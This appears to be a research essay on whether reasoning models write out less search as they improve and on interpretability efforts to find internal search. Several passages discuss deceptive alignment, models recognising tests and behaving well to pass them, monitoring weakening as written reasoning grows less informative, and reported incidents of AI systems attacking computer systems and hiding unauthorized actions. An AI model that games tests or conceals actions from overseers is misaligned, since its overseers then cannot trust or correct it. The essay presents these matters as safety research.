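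This text contains rival approaches, judgments about them and a choice, so it meets the strict definition of search. The straight line was correct and leads immediately to the same formula. A better mathematician would have trusted it and written a fraction of the text. If the argument from chess applies to written reasoning, models should also write out less search as they improve.

### Longer answers during training

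The best-known evidence suggests that visible search increases with competence. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of worked reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and did not favor long or short answers.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response length rose steadily over the same period, into the thousands of tokens. Words that signal second thoughts also became more common, and the use of "wait" rose suddenly at one point. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as typical signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written. So R1-Zero's longer responses included more trying of alternatives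 and more checking.

At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The model was already strong by then, but the old limit had probably been cutting off useful reasoning.

This resembles the early training of the Sokoban agent, which gained more from extra time as it learned to use that time. But R1-Zero started with little habit of reasoning in writing and acquired one through training, so it was never a novice that reasoned at length. Its published length curve also averages over all the training problems, so it would not show whether responses got shorter on problems that had become easy and longer on the rest.

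Response length and skill do not always increase together. DeepSeek-AI had earlier tried the same training on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their responses grew longer too, but they became repetitive and accuracy on AIME did not improve meaningfully. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that models trained to answer questions about images became more accurate while their responses shrank early in training and stayed short. Rewarding longer responses made them longer but left accuracy about the same.

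### Easy problems, hard problems and the best length

The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, writes more on harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it solved 61.8% and wrote 8,793 tokens on average, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. For 1 + 1 it tends to use fewer than 100. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 24.7% of the same problems with an average of 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers barely improved its score, even though this used more tokens in total than R1 did. DeepSeek-AI's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another the way steps within a single long attempt can.

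Models write more on harder problems, so comparisons of length across problems are easy to misread. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that models write more on the questions they get wrong, probably because those questions are harder. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by comparing many answers to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, the shortest chain of thought was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. Across all the benchmarks, the longest was less accurate by 5.4 to 18.8 points. A very long chain often means the model is lost, like the class A chess player who searched to 23 plies.

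Too little reasoning also lowers accuracy. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested many models on ten tasks and found that accuracy peaks at some intermediate reasoning length. According to *D-COT* (2026), Wu and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off: a longer chain has more steps that can go wrong, but a shorter chain has to do more in each step, which makes each step harder to get right.

This invented example illustrates what this implies for stronger models. Suppose a problem contains 24 units of work, and a model puts *k* units into each step. Each step has a 1% chance of failing regardless of its size, plus a further chance of *k*² × 1% for a weaker model or *k*² × 0.25% for a stronger one. The table gives the chance that every step is right.

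| Steps written | Units per step | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 33% | 74% |
| 12 | 2 | 54% | 78% |
| 24 | 1 | 62% | 74% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 55% | 60% |

On the same problem, the weaker model does best with 24 steps and the stronger one with 12. The stronger model's best number rises to 24 when the problem is twice as large. Skill shortens the reasoning on a given problem, but harder problems lengthen it. Comparing an old model on old problems with a new model on new ones could therefore show a rise, a fall or no change in reasoning length.

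*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) reaches the same prediction by different mathematics. It describes a task as a set of independent dimensions, only some of which a model's internal states capture. The best reasoning length is inversely proportional to the number captured, so a model that captures twice as many needs half as many steps. The prediction does not fit the most difficult AIME problems, where the paper finds no clear best length, although longer reasoning can still lower accuracy.

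Gan, Hao and Liu (2025) also provide some direct evidence in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* They trained models by reinforcement learning and found that the reasoning length each model settled on was greater for harder problems and smaller for larger models of the same family. Five training algorithms led to similar lengths, so the result does not depend on one particular algorithm. This is the best support in this literature for the idea that more capable models write less on the same problem. However, like the comparisons of latent planning across model sizes, it concerns larger models rather than more practiced ones.

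### Searchformer and training for brevity

Two papers from 2024 seem to show that models write out less search as they become more skilled. Both describe early experiments on small models, and in both the researchers deliberately removed text.

In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained a network to solve Sokoban puzzles by writing out the steps of the A* search algorithm. A* keeps a list of positions to examine, and at each step it picks the one with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated moves remaining. The training text was a record of every position that A* added to this list or removed from it, followed by the solution.

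They then had the network write 32 different records for each training puzzle. They kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, if it was shorter than the original, and trained the network further on the results. They did this three times and called the resulting network Searchformer. The table compares it with networks that wrote only the solution, on 200 new puzzles.

| Network | Parameters | Puzzles solved optimally | Length of A*'s record relative to the network's |
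|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 86.8% | – |
| Imitates A* | 45 million | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| Searchformer, round 1 | 45 million | 93.5% | 1.06 |
| Searchformer, round 2 | 45 million | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| Searchformer, round 3 | 45 million | 93.7% | 1.34 |
| Solution only | 757 million | 92.2% | – |

By the end, Searchformer's records were 26.8% shorter than those of A*, and it found more optimal solutions than the network that imitated A*. Almost all of the improvement in solutions came in the first round, while most of the shortening came in the second and third. The records got shorter because Lehnert and colleagues selected short ones, although people sometimes cite Searchformer as a system that searches less because it has become better. The experiment does show that the network could leave out much of A*'s search without solving fewer puzzles.

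In the last row, a network with 17 times as many parameters matched Searchformer's result to within the margin of error without writing out any search. Either it had learned patterns that made the search unnecessary, or it did some of the search internally.

Later work found that removing search from the training text can hurt performance. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models to find shortest paths. Models trained on inefficient worked solutions did better on new problems than those trained on efficient ones. *D-COT* describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which removing redundant lines of reasoning from a model's training examples lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 40.0%. Models seem to learn to recover from bad starts by training on some of the attempts that look wasteful.

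### What a length penalty changes

Many developers now shorten reasoning during reinforcement learning by rewarding correct answers less when they are long. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) applied such a penalty to models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's reasoning shrank far more. On GSM8K, a set of grade school word problems, that model could still reach the correct answer with 90% less reasoning. Accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for a model's ability.

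The length penalty made the model write less, and the model's skill determined how much it could leave out before it began to fail. A drop in length after such training is therefore weak evidence of how the model would have developed without the penalty, because it may already have been writing more than it needed.

Reasoning models seem to write more than they need. *ExpThink* (2026) followed a model through about 55 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's average response fell from around 8,000 tokens to 6,300, while the shortest correct response so far to each problem fell from about 5,500 to 1,000. The second figure exaggerates the improvement because it can only go down, and more attempts will lower it by luck. Even so, the model had often solved a problem in a small fraction of the tokens it usually used.

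The length of a model's reasoning text can change without further training. OpenAI reports results for its gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so the same weights produce three typical lengths. Reasoning lengths from two generations of a model are therefore comparable only if the models ran at comparable effort settings.

Training without the penalty is not neutral either. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning, common methods favor lines of reasoning that are easy to follow over rarer and harder ones. The trained model then fails on problems that require the harder ones. Its text could therefore show fewer alternatives because training had suppressed them, even though some problems still required them.

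To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would have to train one model with no pressure on length, save copies along the way, and test every copy on the same problems, sorted by difficulty. R1-Zero's training comes close to this design, but the problems were not sorted by difficulty.

### Multiplication without the working

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) went further than Searchformer in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* and removed the written steps altogether. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. They first trained it to write out the partial products of a multiplication before the answer, so for 12 × 34 it would write 48 and 360, then 408. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model again, then deleted the next token, and so on until only the question and the answer were left.

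The full working for multiplying two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens. After Deng and colleagues gradually removed these tokens during training, GPT-2 Small got 99% of the products right without writing any working, and it was 11 times faster than with the working. Removing the tokens twice as fast gave worse results. When the same model was trained only on questions and answers from the start, it got 0% right on nine-digit numbers and 29% on four-digit numbers. The model needed the written steps to learn multiplication, but not to do it afterwards.

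An earlier paper by the same group, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), compares this with people who have mastered a concept and go straight to the conclusion. The comparison closely resembles the usual account of the chess master, except that here the researchers removed the steps, rather than the model dropping them by itself as it got better.

The method also has limits. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could do only some of the steps internally before its accuracy fell. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved 68% of GSM8K problems with written steps, 51% after the method removed them, and 38% when trained without them. *SIM-CoT* (2025) surveys later methods that replace the written steps with internal ones, including Coconut and CODI. Coconut gives the model a series of unwritten intermediate states and trains it on the final answers. CODI trains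 the model to match a version that writes out its reasoning.

### Fewer steps or unwritten steps

Three people might write only "408" as the answer to 12 × 34. The first knows the answer by heart. The second notices a shortcut, such as doubling 12 × 17 = 204. The third works out 48 and 360 mentally and adds them. The first two needed fewer steps than someone who writes out the partial products, but the third took the same steps without writing them down. All three wrote the same amount, so an observer can't tell from the length of the writing which method each person used.

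GPT-2 Small must be calculating its answers rather than recalling them, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and Deng and colleagues trained it on 808,000 examples. Researchers could study whether it still forms the partial products or has found another method by probing and patching its activations, as they did for Leela's rook.

The same ambiguity affects the larger Sokoban network that wrote no search, and any reasoning model whose written reasoning gets shorter. Like transcripts of chess players thinking aloud, written reasoning leaves out whatever the model did without putting it into words.

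A network can do only a limited amount of computation in this way. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of that limit that researchers at Google DeepMind first defined. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without passing through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model, the number of layers limits the length of that chain between one written token and the next. A model that has to try an approach, see it fail and try another may soon need more steps in sequence than its layers allow, and it then has to write something down to continue.

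### What models solve with no written reasoning

How much models can do within that limit is measurable. A researcher makes the model answer immediately and counts how often it is right.

*Preliminary explorations on latent side task uplift* did this with chains of arithmetic operations. GPT-4.1 was right half the time on problems with about 3.1 operations. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were right half the time at about 3.8 operations, and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5.2. The newer model did better within each company, but GPT-5.2 only matched Claude Sonnet 4, which was released months earlier.

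Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a larger test with 907 competition problems, most of them easy. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 45% of them with no written reasoning and 91% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. So the model needed no written reasoning for about half of the problems it could solve.

Greenblatt chose fairly obscure problems to avoid ones whose answers the model might have memorized. On better-known competitions, Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% right without written reasoning and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones, as one would expect if it remembered the answers. On the obscure problems, its success rate fell smoothly as difficulty increased, which suggests that it was working them out.

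Greenblatt then had Opus 4.5 read the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering. Accuracy rose from 45% to 51%, although the numbers were irrelevant to the problem. Dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem worked about as well, and the framing of the prompt did not seem to matter. Irrelevant text would not help a model that recognized the answer at once, so Opus 4.5 most likely used the extra positions to calculate. If so, at least some of its unwritten work consists of internal steps. Those steps may be mostly arithmetic, since the problems contain a lot of it, and he did not show that the model compares different approaches in this way.

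The ability is fairly recent. Earlier research found that models released before 2024 gained nothing from such filler unless researchers trained them to use it. Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, is the first model in Greenblatt's tests that clearly gained from repeating the problem. Among models that can use the repetition, the benefit seems roughly constant, letting them solve problems that would take a person about 1.3 times as long as the ones they can solve without it.

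These tests work only if the model has nowhere to write out its reasoning. Greg Burnham switched off Opus 4.5's reasoning mode and ran the model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It did almost as well as it had with the mode on. It had been writing its reasoning as long comments in the programming tool it was allowed to use.

Researchers can estimate the least written reasoning a model needs to solve a problem. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) asked models to reason in many formats, including in bullet points, in Chinese and using only numbers. The format mattered little. Each problem seemed to have a threshold number of tokens, above which the model was nearly always right and below which it was nearly always wrong. This threshold is a better measure of the reasoning a model needs than the usual length of its responses, because it leaves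 out text that comes only from the model's default style or settings. If newer models had lower thresholds on the same unfamiliar problems, they would need less written reasoning, but researchers would still have to look inside the models to find out whether they had also stopped searching.

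## What the evidence means for methods that look for optimization inside networks

If researchers found a search process inside a model, they could try to read what goal it serves and, if they disliked the goal, replace it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, calls this strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever its developers want it to aim at, such as doing what the user intends.
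2. Find the internal search process, which must be able to work towards different goals.
3. Rewire that process so that it takes the chosen concept as its goal.

The route-finding program A* steers by the coordinates of a destination, so anyone who changes the coordinates gets a route to somewhere else without rewriting the program. Wentworth thinks that similarly changing the goal of a trained model's internal search would eliminate the "inner alignment" problem, the risk that a model pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting while it is only partly formed.

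A model that can recompute its plans may undo any edit to them, which is a reason to edit its goal instead. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing an inefficient plan on their Sokoban agent, it computed a shorter route and took it.

### What the strategy takes for granted

The strategy requires a search process that researchers can separate from the rest of the model. The search must also use an explicitly stored goal, because a goal that is only implicit in how the search runs can't be swapped for another. To confirm that they have found a search at all, researchers have to recognize the candidates it compares. Wentworth also assumes the "natural abstraction" hypothesis, that different learners, including people and AI systems, tend to arrive at similar concepts. A capable model would then have a concept close to "what the user intends", and developers could point the search at it.

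NicholasKees and janus give some reasons to expect a separable search. A search that can handle many goals has to receive the goal as an input. Like Wentworth, they think that even a system trained for a single goal could use such a search for its subproblems. They also think training may favor separate modules, because in a tangled system most changes to one part break something else.

The Sokoban agent meets these assumptions only partly. Researchers can locate and read the candidate routes it stores. Its preference for short routes is harder to isolate, because it seems to result from how the routes grow rather than from a stored goal that researchers could overwrite. They might redirect the agent by making it treat another square as a target, but they would probably have to rebuild the mechanism to make it prefer long routes.

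### Shah's doubts and Wentworth's answers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Wentworth that retargeting was an interesting baseline, but that the systems people should worry about would probably not run a retargetable search. He thought the claim that they would was very specific, and that too little was known about how intelligence works to give it a high probability. He also argued that search takes too much computation, since a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the result would depend mostly on which plans were generated.

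We can measure in bits how much of the selection a comparison step does. Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of selection, and comparing a million plans supplies about 20 of them. The other 312 must come from whatever process proposed those million plans. If training shaped that process to serve the old goal, a comparison step with a new goal can only pick the least unsuitable of the proposed plans.

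Comparing plans can still improve the result a lot. If the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9 above it. But a better source of proposals could provide the same improvement with far fewer comparisons.

Shah's other reason was that retargeting is useless until interpretability tools are very good. He preferred schemes that benefit from partial understanding, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. Even if a debater could show only that certain neurons were active in its opponent, it could use that to warn that the opponent was thinking about making pathogens.

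Earlier, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah gave about a 70% chance that human-level AI would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades and through essentially current techniques. He also doubted that AI systems would divide neatly into a goal and a model of the world. The two views are compatible, because a model could search for ways to achieve one fixed goal using heuristics that work only for that goal. Such a mesa-optimizer would be hard to retarget.

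Shah and Wentworth spent much of their exchange on what a searching model would look like. Shah first imagined a system that is one big search with one goal. He saw no reason why training would keep such a search general when heuristics specific to its goal would be faster. He then considered a system that sets itself goals and passes them to a search subroutine, but he was unsure what developers should change in that subroutine, since another part of the system chooses the goals.

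Wentworth had something like the subroutine in mind. He answered that the search would call itself to solve subproblems, and that developers should change only the outermost call. For example, if a system is planning a delivery to Seattle, they would change the destination to Denver and let the system set its own smaller goals, such as finding a truck. Shah agreed that training could produce such a design and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing "a more cursory role".

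Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, since people take on arbitrary new goals all the time. Within a couple of years, one person he knew had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. But he thought most people seldom use this ability and "mostly just operate out of cache", repeating answers they already have. If models are similar, a researcher could watch one do ordinary work for a long time without detecting any search.

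### Expertise in one goal may not transfer to another

Another participant objected that although Stockfish's search is general, the heuristics that make it fast estimate only who is winning. If the goal were to collect pawns instead, those heuristics and its tables of solved endgames would not help, and acquiring new ones would probably take a new round of learning.

Under Bertsekas's bound, making up for a tenfold loss of accuracy can take 22 or more extra steps of look-ahead. When developers give a system a new goal, it still searches as deeply but may judge outcomes much less accurately. So even if greater skill doesn't make search harder to find, it may make a search less useful once found. The more a system's strength depends on patterns it learned for the old goal, the weaker it will be at the new one.

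Wentworth agreed that specialized heuristics are faster for most tasks, but replied that systems specialized to that degree would not be generally intelligent, and that most of the catastrophic risk comes from generally intelligent systems. He also expected many heuristics to depend on the environment rather than the goal, as straight-line distance does in a maze. A third participant was willing to accept the loss of efficiency, because retargeted systems might still serve human values well enough. That works only if they don't have to compete with systems that nobody has retargeted, and the participants disagreed about how much competition to expect.

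### Candidates that don't look like moves

NicholasKees and janus question whether researchers would recognize the candidates in a learned search. They infer from the memory experiments with random boards that a chess master's concepts don't cover most possible arrangements of pieces. Some concepts also don't specify exact squares. In a pin, for example, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it, and this can happen anywhere on the board.

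Searching over such concepts is easier because the space is smaller and a larger share of the options are good. The search is also harder to detect, because a researcher who looks for sequences of moves will miss a search over pins, even if the compressed representations don't look like noise.

A network might also search over constraints instead of solutions, as Wentworth's grocery planner did. If every good plan in a chess position must deal with a certain threat, a player can save time by looking for threats first. A network that worked like this might never represent the moves it rules out. NicholasKees and janus add that transformers often seem to reach a tentative answer in early layers and refine it in later ones, so a learned search might use the tentative answer to find constraints, then use those constraints to improve the answer.

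Researchers disagree about whether more capable networks are harder to read. In the interview with AI Impacts, Shah expected them to become easier to read because they would use more of the features that people use. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports evidence for that view from the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network. After design changes meant to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata also writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

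That would help anyone looking for search, since it suggests that compression has not turned the network's parts into noise. But a search consists of many parts working together, so knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show whether a group of neurons compares plans. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis.

### Looking for the steps of a search

In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson (2024) tried to define search precisely enough to help researchers find it. Hudson compared three kinds of search. One generates random options, keeps the best and generates more like them. Gradient descent keeps adjusting a single option. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step. A definition that covers all three has to be something like "a process that starts with sets of options, repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing an action".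 The options can be actions, outcomes or points in between. Hudson calls this definition "useless" because it is far too broad to help researchers recognize search in a network.

A narrower definition of search would miss the kinds of search it excluded. Hudson also doubts that finding a search would necessarily reveal a goal. A process might compare options two at a time without a consistent overall ranking, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. It would have no single objective that researchers could read or replace.

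Hudson therefore suggests looking for the steps that make up a search, such as generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing and selecting options. These are easier to define than search as a whole. In the Sokoban agent, some connections extend routes (generating), others erase routes that run into walls (eliminating), and others make rival routes suppress each other (comparing). Nobody has found a step that scores each route (evaluating).

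The steps can also be hard to tell apart. For example, merging two options into one can have the same result as changing one and dropping the other. But researchers could follow individual steps through training and get some warning when a model starts to assemble them into a search. Taufeeque and colleagues did something like this when they measured the connections between rival routes in saved copies of their agent.

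Hudson wrote most of the post in 2022 and had become less hopeful by the time it came out. The post recommends looking for steps only as a way to reduce the difficulties of a research direction that "may not be worth pursuing".

### What a failed attempt to find search shows

Researchers often test a narrower hypothesis than the one they have in mind, as NicholasKees and janus point out. For example, they may want to know whether a network generates candidates, but test whether it generates them in a format that a probe can read. A negative result is then evidence only against the narrower hypothesis.

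A null result is stronger evidence against search when the tool reliably detects search in networks that do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks a network is 50% likely to search, and that the tool wrongly reports search in 10% of networks that don't. If the tool detects 90% of the networks that do search, a null result lowers the probability from 50% to 10%. If it detects only 60%, the probability falls to 31%, and if it detects 20%, the probability falls to 47%, which is almost no change. If stronger networks search in forms that are harder to read, null results will become both more common and less informative.

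Nobody knows how often these methods would detect search in large language models that use it. Researchers could estimate this by testing the methods on networks they already know use search. NicholasKees and janus suggest auditing games, in which one team typically hides something in a model and another team tries to find it.

The meaning of a null result also depends on why the search has become less visible.

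| What has happened | What the null result means | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The network searches less | It is correct for the inputs tested | Hard and unfamiliar inputs; saved copies from training |
| The network searches in a form the tool can't read | It is a false negative | Causal interventions; extra thinking time |
| Search has moved from written text to activations | It is correct about the text but not about the model | Causal interventions on activations; the same problems with and without writing |
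| Search has moved into training | It is correct for the running network, whose choices still reflect the earlier search | Saved copies from training; unfamiliar inputs |

Hard and unfamiliar inputs are the best test of whether a network has stopped searching. Human players and the Sokoban agent still benefited from search on hard problems even when they needed it less on easier ones. If a network can no longer search, it should do much worse where its stored patterns don't apply. Running the same test on copies of the network saved during training can show whether its ability to search faded or never existed.

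Testing whether a network improves with extra thinking time is a good way to look for search in an unknown form, because it doesn't require guessing how the network represents its candidates. But a network that keeps improving a single plan will also benefit from extra time, and a network limited to one forward pass can't use it at all.

Researchers can also run causal interventions without guessing at the format, by changing the problem instead of the network. Suppose a chess network ranks one move above another. A researcher could alter the board so that the lower-ranked move wins, but only because of something that happens five plies later, and check whether the network switches. A network that compares outcomes that far ahead should switch, while one that reacts only to nearby patterns usually shouldn't. A switch would be evidence that later consequences influence the choice, though the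 network might have learned the longer pattern as a whole.

Interventions on the network itself are harder to interpret. NicholasKees and janus ask what it would mean to make a chess network believe that its king is safe without changing its other beliefs about the position. An edit that ruins the network's play may have damaged something unrelated to search.

There is already evidence that models are doing more of their reasoning outside the text they write. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It is therefore risky to conclude from a short or tidy chain of thought that a model considered no alternatives. These reports don't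 show that either model searches internally, because a model may also leave out steps it no longer needs.

### A null result on routine mazes

The maze that Hubinger described to Filan shows how routine inputs can mislead. Developers train an agent on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. Suppose the agent has learned both habits that work at most junctions, such as avoiding short side passages, and a search that overrides them when they would send it the wrong way. The numbers below are invented.

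In small mazes, the search overrules the habits at 2% of junctions. Researchers suspect that a certain group of neurons carries out the search, so they switch it off at 200 junctions and count how often the agent's choice changes. Switching off any group of this size does some damage, which changes the choice at another 2% of junctions. They should therefore see about eight changes, compared with four when they switch off a random group. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and they would need to test about 1,100 junctions with each group to be likely to detect it.

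The researchers report finding no search. The agent then runs in much larger mazes, where its habits are less reliable and search overrides them at 40% of junctions. With the same weights, the same test on 200 of these junctions would have produced about 84 changes instead of eight. Search did make little difference in the small mazes, but the researchers would be wrong to conclude from this that the agent could not search.

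Small mazes also obscure the agent's goal. Finding the search and its target square would not have shown whether the agent was seeking the arrow or the exit, because both were on that square. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere else, an agent without search might get lost, but one that can search, an ability the routine test missed, may use it to navigate to the wrong place.

Hubinger argues that continuing to train the agent on every new maze it meets would not be enough, because developers can correct the agent only after it has acted. Its first action in a new situation could still be a mistake that can't be undone.

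Tests on unfamiliar inputs can also fail because of what Hubinger calls deceptive alignment. A model whose goal is to reach the arrow might detect that it is in training and go to the exit for now, so that its developers don't change that goal. Moving the arrow would reveal the goal only if the model didn't recognize the new maze as a test.

### Pursuing a goal without searching

Both Hudson and Wentworth think the absence of search could be somewhat reassuring. Hudson writes that conclusive evidence that a model does no search would suggest that it generalizes poorly, which makes deception less likely. Wentworth suggests that if dangerous intelligence requires retargetable search, a system without it may not be very dangerous.

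However, a system can pursue a goal without comparing any options. Hudson uses AI safety researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process can produce many options, evaluate them and choose the best, while a control process produces only one. A thermostat is a control process because it turns the heating up or down by a fixed rule.

Thermostats are harmless because their rule is so simple, but a large network can store much more elaborate rules. In principle, a network that had learned the best move in every chess position would play perfectly without considering alternatives. It would steer the game towards checkmate from almost any reasonable starting position, even against determined resistance, and the effect on its opponent would be the same as if it had compared lines of play. This fits Alex Flint's definition of optimization, quoted by NicholasKees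 and janus, under which an optimizing system reliably moves some part of the world towards a small set of states despite disturbances.

A system without search can also pursue the wrong goal. Suppose an agent has to collect keys to open chests, and its training levels have more chests than keys. A small network with no loops and no search can do well on these levels by learning to go to the nearest key. In a level with plenty of keys and only a few chests, it would keep collecting keys it can't use. Its developers would have the same kind of problem as with the green arrow, but there would be no search process to retarget.

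The learned rules of such systems should fail in situations very different from those in training, where a search might still find a plan. This is less reassuring the more varied the training was. A model trained on a wide range of text and tasks will meet few situations in which none of its rules apply, and many harmful actions consist of familiar steps.

A model can also search outside a single forward pass, by writing out several approaches and comparing them or by running a search program. A language model that can use the chess engine Stockfish plays far better chess than it could alone. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant predicted that general AI systems would build specialized tools for hard tasks, as people do, and not just "optimize within their own head". A researcher might correctly find no search in such a model's forward pass, even though the model and its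 tools together could search very well.

### What interpretability teams are working on

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely, and neither has made finding search its main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems whose solutions would directly help make advanced AI safe, and that it measures its progress on concrete test tasks.

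When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to being tested, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behavior in about 8% of cases. They could do this without knowing whether the model searched or what its goals were.

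Nanda and colleagues also describe a mistake that anyone building a search detector could repeat. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. They improved the usual technical scores for these tools but learned little about whether the tools were useful. Tests on practical tasks then contradicted some of their expectations. For example, they had expected classifiers built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't. A search detector could likewise produce plausible results for years unless researchers test it on networks whose methods they already know.

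Some readers objected to the new approach. One argued that choosing projects by expected impact steers people away from the open-ended research that leads to fundamental discoveries. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with more time and investment.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey cites the fact that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and a series of incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation led it to act that way. They can often make progress without establishing whether the model compared several plans.

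Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but that translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defense. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their text descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another experiment, AI agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

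These methods can be useful even with only partial understanding, as Shah wanted. They also suit NicholasKees and janus's advice to record many things at once when nobody knows which question to ask. A description that mentions an option the model considered and rejected could help reveal search in a form that no one had thought to look for. Similarly, Hudson suggests that spotting an option such as deceiving the user would be a useful warning even if researchers never worked out how the model chooses among its options. But because the descriptions sometimes include invented details, researchers would need to confirm any such finding by another method.

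Others still want to work from a network's mechanisms. Cammarata believes the prospects for this are far better than most of the field has assumed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, hopes to use mechanisms to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan in which researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to predict the model's behavior across a given range of inputs, estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that probability.

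Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in ten million, a test on a million random inputs has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If researchers could estimate the failure rate from the model's structure, they would not need to observe a failure. They also wouldn't have to decide whether part of that structure counts as search or as a heuristic, and because they would follow the model through training, they might notice a heuristic turning into search or the reverse. Winer lists several things ARC still needs before it can do this, beginning with methods that can predict what a wide range of computations will do without running them on samples.
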